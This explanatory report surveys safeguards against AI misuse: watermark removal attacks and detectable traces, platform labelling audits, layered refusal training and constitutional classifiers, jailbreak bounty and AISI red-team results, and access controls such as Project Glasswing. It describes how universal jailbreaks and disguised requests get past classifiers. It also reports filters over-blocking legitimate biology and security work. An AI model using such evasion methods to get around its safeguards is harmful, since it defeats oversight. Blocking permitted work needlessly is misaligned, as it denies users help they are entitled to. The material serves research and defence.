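This is a real concern now that Google's detector is open to the public, because an attacker can divide a prepared batch among many accounts. Lee and Chang therefore add a fresh transformation for each picture, which the detector can recover with a long-term key. They prove that an efficient attacker can do essentially no better than someone who adds random noise √2 (about 1.4) times as strong. In the earlier example, this removes nearly all of the attacker's advantage from aiming.

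The proof covers only changes of a bounded size to the starting noise, so it doesn't rule out an attacker who redraws the picture more freely. It also assumes that the attacker finishes using the detector before receiving the target picture. But as the EFF warned, someone could keep editing and rechecking the same picture.

### Removal can leave traces

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as an ordinary one, which is harder than making the watermark detector miss the mark. Goonatilake and Ateniese tested six removal methods and, for each method, trained a separate detector to recognise the pictures it had processed. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the processed pictures. A single detector trained on all six methods caught 97.6%.

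They then checked five of the methods on 150 watermarked pictures each. A removal attempt succeeded only if the picture lost its watermark, still looked close to the original and showed no detectable trace of the removal.

| Kind of attack | Mark removed | Close to the original | No trace found | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised changes to the pixels | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Redrawing with added noise | 1 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
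| Redrawing guided by the original | 96 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes to the estimated starting noise | 150 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated redrawing of small patches | 150 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

Only one picture in 750 passed. But a platform may not do so well in practice, because each detector was trained on thousands of examples of the method it was meant to detect. The tests don't show that a detector would work on a method missing from its training data.

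Ordinary compression also weakens the traces. For the attack that optimises pixel changes, moderately strong JPEG compression reduced the detection rate to 74.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. A platform that checks millions of pictures would want a much lower false positive rate. At 0.1%, milder compression was enough to cut detection from 98.3% to 27.8%. Goonatilake and Ateniese suggest training detectors on compressed pictures, but they haven't tested this.

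An attacker can also try to hide the traces of removal. In one experiment, additional changes got 99.97% of processed pictures past an existing detector, but a newly trained detector could tell them from clean pictures perfectly. The outcome therefore depends on which side adapts last. Goonatilake and Ateniese also proved that, under idealised conditions, a remover could produce pictures with exactly the same statistics as clean ones. Better removal methods than the current ones may therefore leave no traces.

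A trace is also weaker evidence than a watermark. It suggests that someone ran the picture through a removal process, but people can run genuine photographs through the same process, so the trace doesn't prove that an AI model made the picture. If well under one picture in 100 has been through such a process, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will be wrong about most of the pictures it flags.

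### Is robustness the main problem?

In *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking*, Fernandez, Level and Furon argue that the debate pays too much attention to robustness, which they call "not truly problematic". They believe watermarking has clear advantages over other ways to establish where content came from. In their view, the more important open questions are how people should use and trust a detector's results, and how companies can recognise each other's marks.

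Fernandez, who works at Meta, estimates that checking one picture for a Tree-Ring mark takes about ten seconds, which is too slow to check everything people post on Facebook and Instagram. Even a mark that survives is useless if nobody checks for it. Casual misusers are unlikely to mount any of the attacks described here, so against them a mark only needs to survive ordinary processing.

But the questions that Fernandez and colleagues put first depend partly on security. If one leaked picture is enough to forge a provider's mark, people can't fully trust a positive result. To recognise each other's marks, providers also have to share their detectors or let others query them. According to Fernandez, a watermark is "extremely easy" to attack for someone who knows everything about the detector, and hard but not impossible for someone who knows nothing. A provider that gives its detector to twenty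 social networks makes its marks more useful, but the detector could then leak from any of them.

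## Whether marks reach viewers and change what they believe

Suppose someone posts the fake picture of a flooded railway station on Instagram. Marking changes what viewers believe only if four things happen:

1. The AI provider marks the picture.
2. Instagram reads the mark and keeps it in the file.
3. Viewers see a label.
4. The label makes them doubt the picture, or stops them from sharing it.

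Some misuse never passes through a platform that could label it. In the fake kidnapping, the parent heard the cloned voice over the telephone.

### What the law requires of providers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must mark the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate in a form that software can read. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or altered content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025, *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*).

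The marking duty applies to finished systems, such as an app or a website. A group that only publishes a model doesn't have to mark anything, but a company that builds an app on that model does, even if the app is free and open-source.

The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains how to comply. It is based on the premise that no single kind of mark is enough, so it calls for both signed metadata (such as Content Credentials) and an invisible watermark in pictures, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Very short text, such as an 80-token phishing message, needs no mark.

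Companies that sign the code must also offer a free detector, and they must open it to the public if the public may see the content. Until text detectors become more reliable, companies may limit checks of plain text to verified experts, so Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their text detectors closed to the public. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to check content from different companies. One way is to put a public signpost in each file so that software can find the right detector.

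The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories at the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Only 103 of the 266 signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The November list doesn't include xAI, the image company Midjourney or the voice company ElevenLabs. Article 50 still binds companies that don't sign, and they have to show some other way that they comply.

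Systems already on the market before 2 August had four more months, until 2 December 2026, to add marks. According to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), nobody has to mark content published before August. Old unmarked fakes will therefore stay in circulation.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Like the EU's rules, it requires providers to offer a public detector, but it covers only those with at least a million monthly users. A face-swapping app with 200,000 users would fall under the European law but not the Californian one.

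China's rules, in force since September 2025, go further because they set labeling requirements for platforms as well as AI providers. The regulator seems to enforce them. Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide for advertisers, says that in April 2026 the regulator warned three AI services owned by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and ordered them to fix missing labels.

### How many generators mark their pictures

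Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators before Article 50 applied. Most came from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store. The researchers made at least two pictures with each generator. One prompt asked for "A PhD student" and the other for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a generator refused the second, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then searched the files for metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and read each service's documentation.

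Nineteen of the 50 generators (38%) put a machine-readable mark on at least some pictures. Nine (18%) added a visible mark, and five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription. The journal version of the study, *Missing the Mark* (2026), gives the same percentages.

Large companies marked their pictures much more often than small ones. Eight of the ten services that ran their own models did so, compared with 11 of the other 40. Even when a developer supplied watermarking software with a model, many apps built on that model produced pictures with no detectable watermark. This happened with some models from Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, for example.

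Since the sample came largely from top search results, a casual misuser looking for a free image generator would probably have easily found one that didn't mark its images. The 38% may be slightly too low, because the tests couldn't detect undisclosed watermarks. The share has probably risen since the law took effect.

Compliance was patchy at first, though. Soon after the two laws began to apply, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS tested 13 large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven didn't appear to have a public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every image from the company's own generator.

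### What happens when someone uploads a marked file

In 2025 most platforms showed no label even on content that carried a mark. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that only one of the eight told users the video wasn't real. In a larger test that autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms. The platforms correctly labelled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

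Two audits in 2026 found better but uneven results. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter uploaded more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran their audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, in September. They made 17 files with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours.

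| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | about 33% | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% (5 of 8) |
| X | not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |

The four platforms in the September audit labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%). The two audits used different sets of AI tools, and the second was small, so most of the differences between the columns could be due to chance or to the choice of tools. Instagram's improvement is probably real, because it labelled 15 of 105 images from Google, Meta and OpenAI in March and all five uploads made with those companies' tools in September.

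Many of the failures in March came from mismatches between how generators recorded marks and how platforms read them. The two common places to record that AI made a picture are an ordinary metadata field and the signed manifest of Content Credentials. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), from the standards body that maintains the metadata field, explains that Meta's generator used the field while OpenAI and Google used the manifest. Instagram seemed to read only the field, and LinkedIn only the manifest. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's version of the manifest, which differed from OpenAI's, so pictures that Google had marked could go unlabelled there. IPTC recommends that every generator fill in both places.

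Platforms can also stop labelling content they once labelled. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March but missed OpenAI's video in September, even though the file carried metadata, Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark.

The mark also has to survive on the platform, because people download posts and share them elsewhere. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads, most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still find the companies' own marks. Only TikTok consistently recorded its own AI label in the file. If someone saves a labelled picture from Instagram and posts it on X, X may have no metadata to read.

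European law puts less pressure on platforms than on AI providers. The Code of Practice only "encourages" signatories that run a platform to preserve metadata. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections, public safety and fundamental rights, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one optional way to do so. The AI Act's duty to disclose deepfakes doesn't apply to people who post as private individuals, who may be a large share of users.

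### Labels on real posts

Uploading files with their marks intact tests a platform under easy conditions, because nobody has tried to hide where the files came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 public posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They found most of them by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and the rest by searching for AI-related terms such as "deepfake". Three of the researchers examined 500 posts and identified 75 deepfakes.

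Searches on the risky topics turned up 43 of these deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform label. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 48%. Deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabelled ones weren't all obscure. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found even lower coverage, with no label on more than 83% of the AI-generated posts it classed as misinformation on TikTok and YouTube.

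The fakes in these samples may have come from generators that add no mark, or their creators may have removed the marks before posting. The audits can't separate these causes from a platform's failure to read a mark. Labels were much more common on deepfakes found through AI-related searches, perhaps because people who write "deepfake" in a caption have little interest in hiding how they made the video.

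Five posts carried an AI label although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI when they inspected them. If the labels were correct, they gave viewers information that even a trained observer would have missed.

Platforms sometimes label human-made work as AI-generated, and creators often have no way to correct the error. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal these labels. TikTok tells users they can't remove an automatic label.

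A label may also be hard to find. In the full collection of posts, 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. The others appeared only in the post's description, one or two taps away. If Instagram labels 82% of marked uploads and 60% of its labels are directly visible, viewers immediately see a label on about 49% of marked uploads. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different sets of posts. OpenAI makes the same general point in *Supporting Europe's work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), writing that "labels only help where people encounter content".

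### Whether a label changes what people believe

The most informative experiment on pictures is in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU, the same 24 social media posts and asked whether each post's claim was true. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a false claim. One group saw no labels, and a second saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a third of the posts, because real labelling systems make mistakes.

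Labels helped a little with the posts they were meant for, which were false claims with AI pictures. People correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. If the same difference held outside the experiment and 160,000 people saw a fake, about 4,500 fewer of them would believe it with a label.

However, people treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. When a true claim came with an AI picture, the groups that saw labels were less likely to believe it than the group that didn't. They were also more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures, presumably because the missing label reassured them. Labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. On a scale where zero means guessing, the group without labels scored 0.47 and the groups with labels averaged 0.41. The difference was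 barely statistically significant, and it includes the effect of the deliberate mistakes.

The participants also knew that their task was to spot false claims. Someone scrolling through a feed may pay less attention to labels, or may learn more from them because they weren't already suspicious. The experiment is better evidence of how people interpret a label than of how much labels would reduce belief on a real platform.

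Experiments with text suggest that a label can lower trust in a message without making it less persuasive. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a nationally representative sample of British adults rated texts as less accurate when a label said that AI had written them. This effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and two-sided texts. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The label made no significant difference to how much the message changed readers' views.

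This makes sense if readers judge an argument by its content. A good case for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Labels should matter more when a fake is presented as evidence, like the picture of the flooded station, because such a picture is evidence only if the event happened.

Even then, telling people that a video is fake may not stop it from influencing them. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. Each participant watched a deepfake of a person who appeared to confess to a crime or a moral wrong, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced people who had seen the warning. This was a much harder test for labels than the experiment with social media posts, because a confession is vivid and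 the warning told viewers outright that the video was a deepfake.

Giving viewers further reasons to doubt a deepfake may not help. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, the deepfake showed a supposed witness accusing someone else of a crime, and adding information that made the witness seem less credible did not make the warning more effective. A person falsely shown confessing to a crime therefore can't rely on a label to repair the damage. A label also doesn't help someone whose face appears in a fake sexual video, because the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the video is real.

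### Sharing, and the fakes without labels

Stopping people from sharing a fake could protect more viewers than correcting the beliefs of those who have already seen it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews earlier research, distinguishes labels that describe how a post was made from labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings did more to discourage sharing. Labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to like or share a post.

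A watermark can automatically trigger only the first kind of label. To warn that the flooded-station picture is misleading, the platform has to know that somebody is presenting it as news rather than as material for an emergency drill. This requires a fact-checker or another system to assess the post's claim.

Other studies cited by Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that labelled posts can attract less engagement. This may reduce the spread of some fakes, but it also gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use. Platforms still depend on this disclosure, since creators had applied about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok in the audit.

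Labelling only some fakes may also make the unlabelled ones more convincing. Earlier research on fact-checking labels called this the *implied truth effect*. When some posts carry a warning, people assume the others have passed a check. Höltervennhoff and colleagues observed a similar effect for false claims with human-made pictures, and Rijsbosch and colleagues read several studies as evidence that AI labels can increase belief in unlabelled AI fakes too.

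Whether labels reduce deception overall depends on what share of fakes they cover. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by 2.8 percentage points, that a third of fakes carry one, and that all fakes have equally large audiences. A rise of 1.4 points in belief in the unlabelled fakes would cancel the benefit, because there are twice as many of them. If nine in ten fakes carried a label, belief in the rest would have to rise by about 25 points to cancel it.

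## Refusals and filters in AI services

A hosted AI service can prevent a fake from being made by refusing the request, whereas labels only help once the fake exists. For example, if a voice service refuses to clone a daughter's voice, a scammer posing as her kidnapper has no recording to play, and her parents don't have to recognise a fake over the telephone. Providers have put the most work into filters for language models, mainly to block requests for help with cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

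### Four chances to stop a request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. The provider has up to four chances to withhold the answer.

The first safeguard is refusal training. Before release, the provider shows the model many harmful requests and rewards it for declining them, which makes it likely, but not certain, to refuse similar requests later. Someone who downloads a model can remove this tendency with further training, but users of a hosted service have to get around it with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer anyway. Better training makes jailbreaking harder. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

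Before a chatbot answers a request, a classifier, usually a smaller model, can score how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score is above a threshold, the service blocks the request.

Another classifier can check the answer. Chatbots show their answers as they write them, so this classifier has to start before the answer is finished. It updates its score after every token or every few tokens, and the service stops the answer if the score gets too high. This can catch a dangerous answer to a request that sounded innocent.

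Finally, the service can pass a blocked request to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. When a biology classifier flags a request, the service sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Opus 5 can give less help to someone building a weapon, but an honest user still gets a reply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), users of ChatGPT and Codex can choose to retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This approach makes wrongful blocks less disruptive, but its safety depends on how safe the weaker model is.

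### When miss rates multiply

Each of these layers misses some harmful requests. Suppose that 1,000 such requests arrive and that each of two layers misses 10% of them. The first layer lets 100 through. If the second layer's misses are unrelated to the first's, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the requests get an answer. If both layers miss exactly the same requests, the second stops none of the 100, and 10% get an answer. In general:

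P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Multiplying 10% by 10% is valid only if the layers fail independently, meaning the second is no more likely to miss a request that the first missed than one it caught. In practice, layers often miss the same requests. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may have the same weaknesses, and a well-disguised request can get past both.

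Providers can reduce this overlap by combining different kinds of layer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers, which read the text, with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activity as it processes the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, and used less computation.

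Layers that fail independently on a fixed set of attacks may not fail independently against an attacker who adapts. Such an attacker searches for a request that gets past every layer and can then reuse the trick. A 1% success rate in a test therefore doesn't mean that the attacker will need about 100 attempts for every harmful answer.

Wrongful refusals can add up across layers. If each of two layers blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block 1% if they block the same requests and 2% if there is no overlap. Layers that make different mistakes are therefore harder for attackers to get past, but they can also block more requests from honest users.

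### Constitutional classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the classifiers that Anthropic's current filters build on. The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each entry. Software then translates and rephrases the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the provider edits the list and generates new examples.

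Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that work on most of the forbidden questions in a field. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. If an attacker needs ten detailed answers and has a 60% chance of getting each one, the chance of getting all ten is only about 0.6%. This again assumes that the chances are independent, which they would not be if the attacker had a universal jailbreak.

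Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attacks. None of their 113 reports described a strategy that got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One strategy seemed to succeed, but only because a fault let up to 128 more tokens through after the prototype's classifier had flagged an answer.

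The researchers also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts while adding the layers one at a time.

| Protection | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and request classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The answer classifier stopped three quarters of the attempts that got past the other layers, so its failures only partly overlapped with theirs. The first figure is low because the attackers had often reworded their questions so heavily that even a model without safeguards gave little harmful information.

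The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Sharma and colleagues built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. This version blocked 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and required 23.7% more computation. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not this version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant found a universal jailbreak when the company later challenged the public to break its classifiers.

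### Reading the question and the answer together

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past this design by disguising both the request and the answer. A classifier that checks only the answer can't detect that an innocent word stands for a dangerous chemical. The researchers therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which checks the answer together with the request.

Disguise also worsens the answers an attacker gets, because the model has to work in an unnatural form. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74% to 49% under one such attack and to 32% under another. The gap suggests that attackers may find disguises that reduce performance less.

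Running an exchange classifier on every conversation takes a lot of computing, so the final system works in two stages. The probe checks everything, which adds almost no computing because the chatbot has already computed the numbers that the probe adds up. In an example with Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs 8 billion. The probe sent about 5.5% of Claude's traffic on to a text classifier, and the service based its decision on both scores. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

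In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% figure from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. The larger gain is in efficiency. The new system needs 3.5% as much computing as the rebuilt version, and about a fortieth as much as running an exchange classifier on all traffic.

The evidence that the newer design is also harder to break is weaker. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, attackers found one strategy that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, and none that worked on all eight. Against the older design, they had found 13 strategies that worked on more than five questions in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Experts outside the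 bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, works with AI providers to attack their safeguards and records how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. Testers took ten minutes to get the older model to answer questions about biological misuse, using an already public technique. The newer model took more than seven hours and required a new technique. AISI had still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

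The improvement was very uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological misuse but about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. The time needed to break recent models from different providers also ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. The differences came mainly from how much the companies had invested in defences. Models don't become safe just by becoming more capable. In a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

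Davies calls expert time a rough measure. It probably understates how long an outsider would need, because AISI's testers know the defences well. When they tested OpenAI's biology safeguards, they could read the monitoring models' internal reasoning and switch off some of the protections. A novice would need much longer than an expert to develop the same attack, but much less time to copy a published one. The provider can also block a technique after discovering it, so an attacker may have to find another.

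Attackers' methods have improved as well. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An hour of expert time can now achieve more than it could in 2025, so old and new figures are hard to compare. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested both models with 7,826 harmful goals and found that they resisted most automated attacks. Fixed disguises almost always failed, and most successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's responses. Someone who copies an old trick from a forum is therefore likely to fail against these two models.

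The results for cyberattacks are less reassuring. According to OpenAI's account, relayed by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks also worked on long tasks such as developing an attack, with no apparent loss in the model's skill. OpenAI fixed the specific weaknesses, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

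### The same question from a defender and an attacker

A bank's security engineer and a thief may both ask a model, in the same words, to find weaknesses in the bank's software. This is the *dual-use* problem. If 1,000 defenders and 10 attackers send an identical request, a classifier that receives only the text has to allow all 1,010 requests or block them all, however much it is trained.

For Fable 5, Anthropic divided cybersecurity requests into four groups in July 2026.

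| Group | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software weakness | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many, but block a large share |
| Benign | Fixing a known weakness | Allow |

Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk cybersecurity work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it trusts. This includes work done every day by penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. Anthropic also blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a harmful one has to look very safe to get through. It calls this the *safety margin*. A wider margin blocks more misuse but also more legitimate requests.

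An incident in June 2026 shows how the safety margin can make it unclear what counts as a "jailbreak". According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. Anthropic then found that several less capable models could do everything the researchers had reported, and it argued that they had only entered the safety margin. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

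Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates the severity of a jailbreak by how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. On this scale, a jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell weakness would have been serious before Log4Shell was discovered in 2021, but would score zero today because every scanner can find that weakness. The scale is a sensible measure of added danger, but the score depends on a judgment about what other tools can do, and a provider has an interest in that judgment.

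Biology has the same problem. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they protect people from. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests. Users can now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was therefore not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

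The 85% figure is the drop in requests the service diverts, and it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the service now misses. Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer wrongful blocks in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 also needs careful reading, because part of the drop came from a policy change. The company now lets the model look for software weaknesses, but not write exploits for them.

A service can become safer without becoming less convenient. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. A better model or classifier can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately. But when people send the same request for different purposes, the provider needs to know who is asking, so some companies relax the filters for approved users.

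Fraud is even harder to filter by its text. A fraudulent letter asking customers to confirm their details looks much like one a real bank might send, and a fraudster can ask for a harmless version and change the web address afterwards. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover scams that involve no malware or other hacking, although separate classifiers block some requests outside their scope. AISI suggests that misuses with few legitimate counterparts may be easier to filter without hindering honest users, and it usually found jailbreaks much faster outside biology. The seven-hour figure is therefore weak evidence of how well these services resist the kinds of fraudsters responsible for the crimes in the FBI's statistics.

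## Who gets access to a model, and how its use is watched

A filter that reads only the text of a request can't distinguish a bank's security engineer from a thief, so a provider can also check who is asking. It can demand a payment card or a passport, open its strongest models only to organisations it has vetted, keep records of what people ask, and close accounts. These measures work only while the model's weights stay on computers the provider controls, so the provider also has to protect the weights from theft.

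### Accounts, cards and borders

Most AI services require an account. Opening one takes a minute, so the requirement stops almost nobody, but it lets the provider link a user's requests and close the account if the pattern looks criminal. Requiring a payment card adds a name that a bank has checked. This may deter a pupil who wants a fake nude picture of a classmate, since the pupil may not have a card or may not want the charge to appear on a parent's statement. But a criminal gang can buy stolen cards, and the requirement also shuts out honest people who have no card.

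Usage limits cap the number of requests each account can make. They don't affect a scammer who needs one good script, but they slow down anyone who needs thousands of personalised letters. They also slow down researchers and small companies with large legitimate jobs. People usually get around a cap by opening more accounts.

Identity checks make it harder to open extra accounts. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that Anthropic requires a physical government ID and a live selfie for certain features. A company called Persona runs the check, and Anthropic says it doesn't train models on the data. The check probably deters most casual misusers, who don't want their names attached to what they ask. It is less effective against a gang that can pay a stranger to take it for them. Everyone who takes the check gives up some privacy, including people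 with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a woman asking how to find stalking software on her phone.

Regional blocks apply to whole countries. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 its terms have also excluded companies elsewhere if Chinese firms own more than half of them. Someone in Beijing can appear to be in Singapore by routing the connection through a computer there. The block therefore keeps out ordinary Chinese users, few of whom mean any harm, much more reliably than it keeps out a state hacking group.

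The US export controls that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 went further than any regional block. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. A provider can estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but can't determine their citizenship that way. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the rule took effect immediately, which left no time to build a citizenship check. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. To obey a similar order without a shutdown, a provider would need proof of citizenship from every user in advance.

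### A guest list for Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The model had found thousands of serious software weaknesses that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

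Anthropic had not yet built filters that it trusted to keep these skills from attackers, so it limited access to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits to help them all search their own systems and widely shared open-source code for weaknesses.

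Anthropic limited access to the model to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers to build models with similar abilities before long, perhaps including some developers that wouldn't restrict access, so its limits could only delay attackers. How much the delay helps depends on how quickly defenders fix the flaws the model finds.

In June Anthropic added 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among their sectors. The roughly 200 members are still a tiny fraction of the organisations that need defending. A hospital outside the project benefits when Microsoft fixes flaws in Windows, but nobody uses Mythos to look for flaws in the booking system that the hospital's own staff wrote.

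Allowing only approved users to access a model stops both casual misusers and determined attackers, as long as no approved user abuses the access or loses a password. This is the strictest user control, but it also shuts out the most legitimate users.

### One model under two names

Anthropic loosened its access restrictions on 9 June 2026, releasing Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model, and Mythos has the cybersecurity classifiers switched off. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions never passed a request to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos.

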